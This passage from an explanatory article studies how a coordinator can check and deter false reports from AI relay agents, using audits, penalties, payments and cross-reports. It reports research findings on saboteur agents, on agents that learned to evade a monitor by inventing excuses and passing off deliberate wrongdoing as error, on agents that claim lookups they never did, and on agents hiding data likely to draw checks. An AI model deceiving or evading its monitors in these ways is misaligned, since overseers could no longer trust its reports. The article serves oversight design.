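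The language-model robots were unpredictable in how much they re-checked. Their prompt described re-checking as the only way to catch false values but did not specify how much to do. Under the same prompt, a robot made anywhere from 1 to 13 re-checks in an episode, with an average of 8.2. In the worked case above, one draw per neighbour would give a bound of 0.27, and 13 would give 0.98. Adding neighbours did not reliably raise q. In teams of six, q for the scripted robots rose from 0.37 when the reporting robot had one neighbour to 0.89 when it had four. For the language-model robots, it peaked at 0.84 with three neighbours and fell to 0.72 with four.

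This matters because, according to the study's analysis, false reports can do more damage without being noticed when re-checks are less likely.

Anand and Pappas propose fixing the amount of re-checking by rule. After a deadline, the team accepts no new records, and each neighbour uses a reserved number of draws, R, for re-checks. This also gives late records more chances of a re-check than they would otherwise have. To guarantee a given q, the sum of R/E over the neighbours must be at least ln(1/(1 − q)). With three neighbours and ten entries each, a q of 0.9 requires eight reserved draws per neighbour. Anand and Pappas did not test the rule, but the idea is easy to apply to a coordinator built on a language model. Ordinary software can count the re-checks and enforce a minimum, so that the number doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a given run.

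### Where to place a limited number of checks

Random selection gives every report the same chance of being re-checked, although some matter far more than others. The average saving from a re-check is the chance that the report is false, multiplied by d and by the loss if nobody notices. Suppose 2% of reports are false and d is 0.9. If a false report on the pump's paintwork would cost $100, a re-check saves $1.80 on average. If a false report of "no overheating" would ruin a $10,000 motor, a re-check saves $180 on average. At $5 per re-check, only the second is worth making.

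The coordinator has to judge the stakes by what would happen if the report were false, because a dangerous false report can look routine. IAEA inspectors set their targets in a similar way, aiming for a 90% chance of detection for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and generally 50% for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium.

Stakes are harder to judge when agents build on one another's work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, use the structure of the system as a guide. Their scheduler tracks which outputs depend on which, and gives each output an exposure score:

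exposure = (rounds since its author's last audit) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

An output's score adds to its own exposure and to that of every later output it can reach, until an audit interrupts the path. The scheduler chooses the audit that would remove the most total exposure, recalculates, and repeats until its budget runs out.

Suppose four agents form a chain in which each passes its output to the next, and all were last audited one round ago. Their outputs have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. Auditing the first output keeps its score of 4 from reaching three later outputs, a reduction of 12. Auditing the second keeps 4 + 3 from reaching two later outputs, a reduction of 14. Auditing the third keeps 4 + 3 + 2 from reaching one later output, a reduction of 9. The scheduler therefore audits the second output, which covers the work of two agents and still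 protects the two after them.

The auditor is a language model that reads everything on the paths leading to the chosen output, back to the previous audits. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the output and reruns the affected part. In the last round, the scheduler always audits the agent that produces the final result.

In the tests, a fifth of the agents had instructions to make the task fail by inserting wrong claims or corrupted results. On 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy was 92% without the saboteurs and 39% with them. Auditing 40% of the candidate outputs raised it to 86%. On AgentsNet, a benchmark of coordination problems, the score fell from 0.816 to 0.441 and recovered to 0.821 with auditing.

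The protection required considerably more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. On AgentsNet, the audited system used 54,500 tokens per task, compared with 39,500 for the sabotaged system without audits and 26,700 for a system with no saboteurs. PeerGuard, which has agents inspect one another in every round, scored slightly higher at 0.836 but used 65,800 tokens. Across three benchmarks, BRA-Audit used 17% to 41% fewer tokens than PeerGuard or a debate among agents.

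The researchers also varied the share of outputs audited and compared their placement of audits with random placement at the same budget. The research scores come from a benchmark in which agents develop research ideas together.

| Share of outputs audited | Reasoning accuracy | Research score | Tokens per reasoning question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 0.757 | 6,900 |
| 40%, placed at random | 82.0% | 0.821 | 8,010 |
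| 40%, placed by exposure | 86.0% | 0.902 | 8,180 |
| 60% | 87.3% | 0.906 | 9,570 |
| 100% | 89.3% | 0.897 | 11,310 |

Placing audits by exposure worked better than placing them at random and used nearly the same resources. Random audits alone raised reasoning accuracy from 39% to 82%, so most of the benefit came from auditing itself rather than from where the audits were placed. More audits meant more false alarms. In reasoning runs without saboteurs, the auditor wrongly flagged none of the runs when it audited 20% of outputs, 4.7% when it audited 40%, and 12% when it audited everything.

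These results may not carry over to a relay that alters five readings out of 100. The saboteurs were trying to ruin the whole task, which probably made the sabotage easier to spot. The exposure score also ignores how important outputs are, because it only counts how many depend on a report. The pump report feeds a single decision, so it would score low even though the motor depends on it. A coordinator could correct for this by multiplying the score by the loss a false report would cause.

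Another rule is to re-check wherever agents disagree, which can leave fewer or more errors than random checks, depending on how often shared bad evidence misleads the agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. If bad evidence makes them wrong 80% of the time, checking the close votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If it makes them wrong 90% of the time, checking the close votes leaves 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. At 90%, nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong, and these are never re-checked if only close votes are.

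Ranking the votes by how much a check is expected to help does best in the second case, leaving 6.7% wrong. But that ranking requires knowing how often each kind of vote is wrong, which Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating from a sample that includes both close and lopsided votes. This is a good argument for combining the two approaches. A coordinator can use most of its budget to check high-stakes reports and the rest for random re-checks. The random re-checks show how often each kind of report is false and keep q above zero for reports it would otherwise ignore.

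Random checks might also deter misreporting if the penalty is large enough, but there is little evidence from language models so far. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades to another, which audited 30% of the proposals. When the auditor checked one random claim per audit, 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked all four claims. The researchers take this as a sign that light spot checks are enough to discipline the trader, but the single-claim audits never caught anything, and with the standard rewards, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even without audits. The trader seems to have behaved well for some other reason, perhaps because it had little inclination to cheat.

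The timing of a check also matters. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the failure appeared much later. A check made only at the end gives the error time to spread. But Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-VERIFIER* that, for a programming agent, late checks can work about as well as constant ones at a lower cost. Comparing alternative actions only in the final steps, about 4% of the total, solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost of running the agent without checks, while comparing them at every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. Those checks were used to choose the agent's next action, not to test reports, but the results suggest putting a check just before a decision that is hard to reverse. For the pump, that would be before the coordinator decides to leave it running for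 another day.

A re-check also has to lead to a correction. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but the response never removed the error. If the coordinator finds that one pump reading is false, it should re-read the rest of the log and reconsider any decision that relied on the report.

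## Rewards and penalties for accurate forwarding

A re-check catches a false report after the relay has sent it. If the relay also loses something each time it is caught, the prospect of a re-check may stop it from sending false reports at all. The number of re-checks needed depends on what the relay can gain from a false report and what it loses if caught.

### When accuracy pays

Let b be how much more the relay gains from an undetected false report than from an accurate one. For the pump relay, b is the extra uptime reward it collects by hiding the overheating. If the coordinator catches the false report, the relay loses that gain and receives a penalty, P. As before, q is the chance of a re-check, d the chance that a re-check exposes a false report, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm.

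On average, a false report earns the relay

b − qd(b + P).

An accurate report earns nothing extra and costs the relay P whenever there is a false alarm, so its average value is −qfP. Accuracy is therefore the better choice if

q[d(b + P) − fP] ≥ b.

If b is 10, P is 90 and d is 0.8, the coordinator must re-check at least 12.5% of reports when there are no false alarms, and about 13.2% when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

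There is often a limit to what the relay can lose. The table shows how q must rise as P falls, with b still at 10 and d at 0.8.

| Penalty P | Re-checks needed if f = 0 | Re-checks needed if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1.25% | 1.3% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| 40 | 25% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| 2.5 | 100% | not possible |

Even a coordinator that re-checks everything needs a penalty of at least b(1 − d)/(d − f), about 2.7 here. With a smaller penalty, the relay gains more from undetected false reports than it loses from detected ones.

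Only the ratio of P to b matters, so halving the uptime reward reduces the necessary re-checks as much as doubling the penalty. The simplest remedy, where possible, is for the operator to pay the relay a flat fee, which would make b zero and leave the relay no reason to hide the overheating.

When there are false alarms, a very large penalty might lead an honest relay with limited funds to refuse the job. With P at 90 and q at 13.2%, an honest relay loses about 0.6 per report on average. With P at 990 and q at 1.3%, the average loss is nearly the same, but it comes as a rare, undeserved charge of 990.

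The tolerance also affects how many re-checks are necessary. In the earlier example, temperature measurements had a standard deviation of one degree. Suppose the relay lowers a hot reading by two degrees, with b at 10 and P at 90. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, the relay does better by reporting accurately once q reaches about 28%, despite the many false alarms. With a tolerance of 2.77 degrees, q must reach about 40%. With 4 degrees, no value of q is high enough, because a re-check catches only 8% of these false readings.

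Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study the same problem for benefit claims and loan applications. They assume that the penalty at least cancels the payment a liar receives. One of their examples is Virginia's rule for toll evaders, who owe the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. They prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can never hurt whoever runs the audits. The proof does not cover false alarms, because truthful agents in their model never pay a penalty.

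Das and colleagues also judge an audit plan by the worst behaviour that is still in the agents' interest. This precaution is sensible here because at exactly 13.2% the relay does equally well by lying. For the same reason, *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), which models a government that checks reports from producers, requires truth to be better than lying by a fixed margin. The margin also protects against underestimating the gain from a lie. If the pump's coordinator wanted a margin of 5, it would re-check 20% of reports, and accuracy would still be the better choice for the relay if b turned out to be 15 instead of 10.

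### Re-checks the relay cannot avoid

The inequality assumes that the coordinator re-checks a share q of reports. But if the penalties work, nearly every report is accurate and each re-check looks like a waste of money. A coordinator that decides case by case has an incentive to skip them, and a relay that expects this has no reason to be accurate. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* therefore requires a binding commitment to the audits, along with fines that the government can collect. Software that enforces a minimum number of re-checks would give the pump's coordinator such a commitment.

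The inequality also assumes that q is the same whatever the relay reports. If the coordinator re-checks only reports of overheating, q is zero for reports of normal temperatures, so no penalty can deter a relay from falsely reporting that temperatures are normal.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which a model answers a question and then scores how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a score, a verifier estimates the part's influence by replacing it a few times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the gap between its score and the verifier's estimate. Because the estimate is noisy, the model loses some points even when the verifier checks a truthful score.

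If the verifier checks the parts that the model calls important more often, the model can avoid losing points by calling influential parts unimportant. A simulated agent that always maximised its points gave an importance score of zero to 36.9% of the influential parts. When the checks did not depend on the scores, it reported everything truthfully. Making 10% of the checks independent of the scores restored truthful reporting to about 98%, without increasing the total number of checks.

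Five language models chose between truthful and distorted reports under the same rules. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option, they almost always switched to the one with the higher payoff. They adapted much less when the prompt only described the audit rule. A relay may therefore stay truthful if it has to work out for itself that lying has the higher payoff, but an operator shouldn't count on this with more capable models.

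### Paying a chain of relays by results

The coordinator can also skip re-checks and pay relays based on the outcome. Feldman, Chuang and colleagues (2005), in *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing*, worked out such payments for computer networks, where data travels in packets through a chain of routers with different owners. Forwarding a packet uses a router's resources, so a router may prefer to drop it. Links between routers also lose packets by accident. The sender sees only whether the packet arrived, so it can't tell which router dropped a missing packet, or whether any did.

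Let c be the cost of forwarding, k the chance that a link loses the packet, and n the number of routers. The sender pays nothing if the packet fails to arrive. If it arrives, router i receives

c / (1 − k)^(n − i + 1).

The exponent is the number of links between router i and the destination. With three relays, a cost of 1 and a 10% loss on each link, the payments are

1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37, 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

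The first relay receives the most because its payment depends on three more links. If everyone forwards, a packet that reaches the first relay has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of being delivered. The relay's average payment is then 0.73 × 1.37 = 1, which just covers its cost. In practice, the sender would add a little to this payment to make forwarding clearly worthwhile.

The packet has to cross four links, so it arrives 65.6% of the time. The sender therefore pays 65.6% of 3.72 on average, or 2.44. The relays also spend 2.44 on average, which is the sum of their probabilities of receiving the packet (0.9, 0.81 and 0.729), so the sender pays nothing extra for being unable to see what happens inside the chain.

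The sender also doesn't have to deal with each relay directly. It can use what Feldman and colleagues call a recursive contract, in which each relay hires the next one. On delivery, the sender pays the first relay 3.72, the first pays the second 2.35, and the second pays the third 1.11. The relays keep the same amounts as before, and the sender still pays 2.44 on average. The sender must still know how many relays there are and what forwarding costs them. If the costs are unknown, a relay may be able to keep part of what the sender meant for the others, and the paper leaves open whether recursive contracts still work.

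Watching each hop wouldn't save the sender money either. The sender could then pay each relay 1.11 whenever the packet reached the next one, but its average bill would again be 2.44, because the relays already receive only their costs and would refuse to work for less. If the watching costs something, the sender is worse off.

Watching relays gives them a stronger reason to forward. Without it, a relay that expects a later one to drop the packet has no reason to forward, so a chain in which every relay drops packets can also be stable. With payment at each hop, forwarding is a relay's best choice whatever the others do. Feldman and colleagues list the lack of this guarantee under payment on final delivery as an open problem, along with collusion between relays.

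Their model also favours short chains. They compare two routes with the same total forwarding cost and practically the same chance of delivery, one with two relays and the other with three. By their formula, the average bills are 1.13 and 1.16. (The paper prints 0.948 and 1.313, which do not follow from the formula, but the shorter route is cheaper either way.)

*Designing Enforceable Network Contracts* (Lychev and Feamster, 2009) compares contracts that cover a whole path with contracts between pairs of neighbouring networks. When path-based contracts give every network a reason to forward, a constant amount of monitoring is enough for all of them to make a profit. Pairwise contracts lack this property. Path-based contracts also let the sender recover its money when a network behaves maliciously, which pairwise contracts do not guarantee.

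A similar arrangement for a chain of relay agents would base everyone's pay on one comparison between the source and the final report, so the coordinator would not need to check each relay separately. But the result about constant monitoring assumes rational parties and concerns forwarding traffic, so it does not show how often a coordinator should compare the contents of reports.

### From delivery to accuracy

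Anyone can see whether a packet arrived, but a report can arrive on time and still be false. If the coordinator paid relays on delivery, a relay that removed the high-temperature readings from a pump's log would still be paid. To pay for accuracy, the coordinator must wait for an outcome that shows whether the report was true.

Suppose that in 10% of cases, hidden overheating burns out the motor before the relay's payment is due. This 10% replaces q × d in the inequality. If b is 10 and there are no false alarms, P must be at least 90. A motor can also burn out after an accurate report, and if the relay is penalized for that too, the penalty must be larger. If the chance of this is 2%, P must be at least 112.5.

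Outcomes also expose false all-clears, but not false alarms that the coordinator acts on. If the relay falsely reports overheating and the coordinator stops the pump, nobody learns whether the motor would have survived. A relay that gained from stopping the pump could therefore lie without later events exposing it. The coordinator would need to directly re-check some of the reports that lead it to stop.

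Results from economics suggest that limited verification can be a serious obstacle. Watson's *Contractual Chains* studies parties who can make contracts only with their neighbours in a network. If outsiders can verify what everyone did, a suitable contracting procedure can support an efficient outcome in any connected network. But Watson (2024) also proved that with three or more parties and only partly verifiable actions, in some cases no procedure works, even though suitable contracts exist. Outsiders can at best partly verify whether a relay read a log honestly, so the favourable result may not apply to relays.

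A careless relay can also be right by luck. Feldman and colleagues study a similar case, in which a router chooses between good and poor service, and poor service sometimes succeeds. Suppose a careful relay spends 1 and reports correctly 90% of the time, while a careless one spends nothing and reports correctly 60% of the time. If the payer can see which reports were correct, the cheapest contract that makes careful work worthwhile pays the relay 1.33 for a correct report and fines it 2 for a wrong one. On average, the relay then earns 1 for careful work, which covers its cost, and nothing for careless work.

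If the payer cannot impose fines, it has to offer 3.33 for a right report to make care worthwhile. A careful relay then receives 3 on average, three times its cost of taking care. The payer can therefore sometimes still buy accuracy when penalties are capped, but it has to offer a larger reward.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent

A penalty costs a company money, but for a relay agent it might be a charge to the company that runs it, the loss of future work, a number in its instructions, or a lower reward during training.

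Charging the operator gives the people who run the relay a reason to change its model or instructions. b and P are then the operator's gain and loss. This makes sense when another firm owns the relay, but in the pump example the plant would only be fining itself.

Losing work is a penalty only if the relay, or its operator, benefits from having it. Feldman and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for wireless networks because it sent traffic around nodes that failed to forward it, which relieved selfish nodes of the work they were trying to avoid. Replacing an untrustworthy relay still protects the coordinator, even if it has no deterrent effect.

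Penalties that exist only in a model's instructions have had mixed results. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents based on the Grok model in a simulated town where they could steal from, threaten or attack one another. Other agents could report these crimes from anywhere, and the offender lost points if a report was proven. The proof came from witnesses in one set of runs and from a signed record of every action in another.

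The penalties did not stop the main offender, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Penalized agents typically committed their next crime one hour of game time after the penalty. The main offender had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

But this was a weak test of deterrence, because agents still gained more from crime than they lost on average. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly calculated that an agent gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the average penalty was 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. An agent that only maximized its points would also have continued. At the signed record's proof rate, agents would have had to report at least 38% of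 crimes for the average penalty to offset the gain.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses. The signed record may have deterred crimes, but the prompts also differed. Agents in the signed-record runs read that a reported crime "is always proven", so the wording alone may have had an effect.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested punishment in a public goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. Letting players punish one another is known to increase contributions among people, but the paper found no such increase among language models of any size it tested.

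Bańka and Chudziak ran a trading experiment in which a risk manager checked a trader's proposals. They varied the penalty and the share of trades audited, which ranged from none to all. The trader could attach claims that the manager could check, such as the purpose of the trade and whether its risk was within the limit. They ran 200 trades for each setting and repeated this five times.

The claims had a clearer effect than the audits. With claims, the manager approved more than 96% of acceptable trades close to the limits, at every level of auditing. Without claims, it approved about 9% of these trades when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. Going from no audits to auditing everything slightly reduced the two agents' combined payoff, from 1.64 to 1.54 per trade, because audits and penalties have costs.

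Bańka and Chudziak derive a condition for deterrence that is the same as the inequality above, except that it leaves out false alarms and adds the cost of writing the claims. The next table applies this condition to their three penalty settings but omits the writing cost, which is small. The manager audited 30% of trades, so it could detect at most 30% of false claims.

| Gain from an approved bad trade | Penalty | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the rules |
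|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Lying should have been profitable in the first two settings but not in the third, yet rule-breaking was rare in all three. The researchers describe this as robustness to temptation, but a weak inclination to cheat would explain the trader's behavior at least as well. The experiment did not vary the penalty without audits, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

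### Penalties during training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If penalties for false reports lower the reward often enough during training, the model should produce fewer of them, whether or not it is motivated by points mentioned in its instructions.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea. An agent performs a task, and an evaluator rewards it after seeing only part of its work, such as the final answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of the agent's work and either accuses the agent of deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, decides whether the record supports the accusation. If it does, the monitor earns a reward and the agent receives a penalty. The monitor loses points for false accusations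 and for deception it misses.

The paper proves that the agent will be honest and the monitor accurate under certain conditions. At least one of the truly best ways to do the task must be honest. For every deceptive strategy, the average penalty must exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's limited view, as in the deterrence inequality. The verifier can make mistakes, but its average error on any case must be less than half the reward for a correct accusation. Otherwise, the monitor might score better by falsely accusing an honest agent than by correctly reporting no deception.

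The penalty also has to allow for deception the monitor misses. For tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues argue that any penalty weight above 1 cancels the gain from deception. This holds only if the monitor catches nearly all deception. In their search task it caught 76% to 91%, depending on the verifier, and at 76% the weight would have to be above 1.3.

The experiments covered three settings. In the role-playing task, the agent plays a professional with a hidden aim or a mistake it hasn't admitted, and a user asks about it. In the search task, the agent answers questions and has access to a forbidden tool that reveals the answers. In the shopping task, it has to buy a product without using two restricted tools. Training started with models that had already learned to deceive because they were rewarded only for success. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest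 model in the study.

| Training | Deception in role-playing | Forbidden tool use in search | Honest success in search | Honest success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that writes a critique | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that trains along with the agent | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

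A smaller monitor with about 3 billion parameters worked about as well as one the same size as the agent. A language model judged the role-playing answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of a sample of 480.

The method suits relays if the monitor can see what the relay saw. During training, the pump's operator could give the monitor the sensor log, but once the relay is in use, the coordinator has only its report. Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent stays honest after learning that nobody is reading the full record, which is the situation that matters most for a relay.

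### Do penalties teach concealment?

Critics of penalties worry that a relay will learn to avoid them by making its false reports harder to detect rather than by reporting accurately. In the pump example, suppose the coordinator re-checks 20% of reports, with b at 10, P at 90 and no false alarms. The relay gains nothing by lying as long as re-checks catch at least half of the false reports they examine. If it finds a kind of false report that re-checks catch only 40% of the time, it gains by lying again. A larger penalty would remove that gain, but it would also increase the reward for finding false reports that are even harder to detect.

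Li and colleagues found that when they trained agents with a fixed monitor that gave verdicts, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Their explanation is that the agent tries many ways of answering, and once a deceptive answer gets past the monitor, training rewards it and makes it more common. In the role-playing task, agents learned to invent respectable reasons for what they had done, to blame an audit on unrelated causes, and to present deliberate wrongdoing as an honest mistake.

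The proposed remedy is to keep training the monitor so that it learns new disguises as they appear. The difference in results between the last two rows of the table supports this, because the two methods differ only in whether the monitor keeps learning. But once training stops, a relay that keeps learning in use could find the monitor's weaknesses.

Another remedy is to use checks that persuasive wording cannot influence. The verifier in these experiments first uses a simple text search to confirm that the evidence the monitor quotes appears in the record. Without that search, the verifier accepted 50.6% of unsound accusations, and the agent ended up using the forbidden tool almost every time. For the pump, comparing reported temperatures with the sensor log is safer than asking another model whether the report sounds honest, because a relay can learn to write a convincing explanation without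 changing the logged temperatures.

A relay can also conceal information by reporting less. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated agent hid whatever was likely to attract a check. Setting aside a few checks that do not depend on the report, as they did, removes most of this incentive. This works only if the checker has its own list of what to check, rather than only the readings that the relay chose to send.

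The operator should also avoid punishing bad news. In the role-playing task, the model that rated answers often gave lower scores to agents that admitted their mistakes, even though the researchers wanted honesty. Avoiding that lower score is part of what an agent gains by lying. If the plant reduced the pump relay's reward whenever the relay reported overheating, b would increase and the plant would need more re-checks to keep the relay accurate.

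## Comparing reports from several agents at a coordinator

Penalties for false reports work only if the coordinator detects some of those reports, and it can't always check the source. The pump's sensor log may be gone by the time a question comes up, or the coordinator may have no access to it. The coordinator can then ask other agents. A cross-report is another agent's report to the coordinator on the same fact or handoff.

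Some cross-reports are second observations, as when another agent also reads the pump's log and reports how many readings were above the limit. Others are receipts, which record what one agent handed to another. For example, a summarising agent between the relay and the coordinator might confirm that the relay sent it a message with five high readings. A second observation can show that the relay misread or misreported the log. The summariser never saw the log, so its receipt can only help to show at which handoff the readings disappeared.

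### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose the relay and one witness each read the log and report whether the pump overheated. Each is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and the pump had a 50% chance of overheating. They will disagree 18% of the time, and when they do, either one is equally likely to be wrong. When they agree, there is only about a 1.2% chance that both are wrong. One witness is therefore good for detecting errors but can't show which agent made them.

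Another witness can break the tie. Suppose the relay reports normal temperatures and witnesses A and B both report overheating. The chance that the pump overheated is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 90%.

The same calculation is easier with odds. An observer who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to report overheating when it happened as when it didn't. Each witness's report therefore multiplies the odds of overheating by nine, and the relay's contrary report divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, that gives 1 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or nine to one.

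Now suppose B never opened the log and copied A's answer. B's report adds nothing, so the odds are 1 × 9 ÷ 9 = 1, and the chance of overheating is 50%. The coordinator received the same three reports in both cases. Even a modest chance of copying weakens the conclusion, as the next table shows.

| Chance that B copied A | Chance that the pump overheated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 77% |
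| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Adding witnesses helps only if they check for themselves. Three independent witnesses who contradict the relay would raise the estimated probability of overheating to 98.8%, but ten witnesses who all copied A would leave it at 50%.

The answer also depends on how common overheating is. If the pump overheats on one day in 20, the odds of overheating start at 1 to 19. Two independent witnesses who contradict the relay raise the chance to only 32%, so the relay's report is still more likely to be right than wrong. The coordinator should check the pump anyway, since a check costs $5 and the motor costs $10,000.

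These calculations treat the relay as an honest observer that sometimes makes mistakes. A relay that would report normal temperatures whatever it saw provides no evidence, so the coordinator should ignore its report instead of dividing the odds by nine. Starting from even odds, two independent reports of overheating then make the chance of overheating 98.8%, or 90% if B copied A. More generally, the coordinator can give less weight to reports that benefit the agent making them and more to reports that go against its interests. For example, a relay that loses its uptime reward by reporting overheating has little reason to do so falsely.

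Even 98.8% is only the chance that the report was wrong. If a summariser also handled it, the error may not be the relay's.

### What makes witnesses independent

Witnesses are independent here if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. Separate agents are often not independent. Two copies of the same model may misread a badly formatted log in the same way, and two agents working from the same summary will both miss whatever it leaves out. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's voting model, shared bad evidence could make even unanimous votes unreliable.

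To test whether the relay is faithful, the coordinator needs witnesses that read the same log as the relay, even if the sensor is faulty. To find out whether the pump is hot, it needs at least one witness with a different sensor, because three agents that accurately read a broken thermometer will agree on the wrong temperature.

The coordinator also needs some assurance that a witness did its own lookup. Wang and colleagues found agents that claimed lookups they had never performed, and a witness that does this after seeing the relay's report is only repeating it. The coordinator can make this harder by asking for a detail that the relay's report did not contain, such as the time of the highest reading. An agent that guesses at random among 100 timestamps will be right 1% of the time.

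### Receipts along a chain

The use of receipts comes from networks in which phones or laptops forward one another's messages. A selfish device may drop a message to save resources, then claim to have forwarded it. In *Sprite*, Zhong, Chen and Yang (2003) proposed a credit system meant to give devices a reason to forward messages and to report honestly what they did.

Singh and Shrimpton's *Verifying Delivered QoS in Multi-hop Wireless Networks* describes a payment scheme in which each device on a message's path derives a receipt from the message's contents. The device stores the receipt and submits it to a central clearing service when it next has a connection. The sender pays with credit bought from the service in advance. The service uses the receipts to work out whether the message reached its destination, and pays the devices under rules that make honesty their best strategy. The devices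 don't need tamper-proof hardware, which an earlier scheme with virtual coins required.

In a simplified example of such payments, forwarding a message costs a device 1. The service pays the device 1 for a receipt alone, and 3 if the next device also submits a receipt for the same message. A device therefore earns 1 if it drops the message and 3 − 1 = 2 if it forwards it. It can't earn the higher payment just by claiming to have forwarded the message, because the evidence comes from its neighbour.

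However, neighbours can collude. *Sprite* covers several forms of collusion, including schemes that involve a sender who doesn't want to pay. In the simplified example, the destination could help the sender by withholding its receipt. The last device would then receive 1 instead of 3, and if the sender pays only what the devices receive, its bill falls by 2. Charging the sender the same amount whichever receipts arrive removes that saving. Devices could also pass along a receipt without the message itself. A receipt from the destination guards against this, as long as the destination wants the message and isn't colluding.

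Singh and Shrimpton wanted to find out which device had delayed a message, so that only prompt devices would be paid. In one of their trial designs, each device signs a record when it sends a message on. The record contains the time and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. The next device submits this record to a central authority along with its own. The authority receives the record from both sides of the handoff, so a device can't give its neighbour one time and the authority another.

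But the authority may still be unable to tell who is lying. Suppose the sender and the destination are honest, but the devices between them collude to hold the message for a long time and sign old timestamps so that their handoffs look prompt. The destination truthfully reports that the message came late. Now suppose those devices are honest, and the sender and destination collude. The message arrives on time, but the destination waits before signing for it. In both cases, the authority sees prompt handoffs followed by a late arrival, so it knows that somebody lied but can't tell which side to penalise.

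Singh and Shrimpton prove that no protocol can rule out cheating if the devices are untrustworthy and can backdate their records without limit. They propose either putting a trusted computing component in every device or using a form of payment that makes cheating unprofitable.

Missing facts cause the same difficulty in a chain of relay agents. Suppose the pump relay reports that it sent the summariser five high readings, but the summariser reports that it received none. The conflict narrows the search to one handoff, but either agent could be lying, or the message could have been cut off on the way. The relay can protect itself by asking the summariser for a signed acknowledgement containing the message's hash. If none arrives, the relay can tell the coordinator before the summary goes out.

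The coordinator can use hashes to check which text the summariser received, then compare the summary with that text. Hashes can't show whether the summary is faithful, because they match only if the text is identical. Receipts also can't reveal a false report at the start of the chain. If the relay leaves the hot readings out of its first message, every later agent can truthfully confirm that it received a message without them.

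### Unsigned messages and the two-thirds rule

The clearest illustration of how much signatures help is a computer science problem about components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes it in terms of generals surrounding a city. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

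With three generals and unsigned messages, comparing reports can't reliably identify even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying about the order, or the commander may have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so can't tell which of them is the traitor.

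If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Since Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two cases apart, it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander orders it to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups, showing that coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. If a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of m generals. The traitor would control only m parts, which the method could handle. But no method lets three generals cope with one traitor, so the method for 3m generals can't exist.

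Four generals can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant repeats the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it has received. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 lies, each of the other lieutenants has two correct copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants all have the same three orders after exchanging them. They then make the same choice, using a default such as "retreat" when there is no majority.

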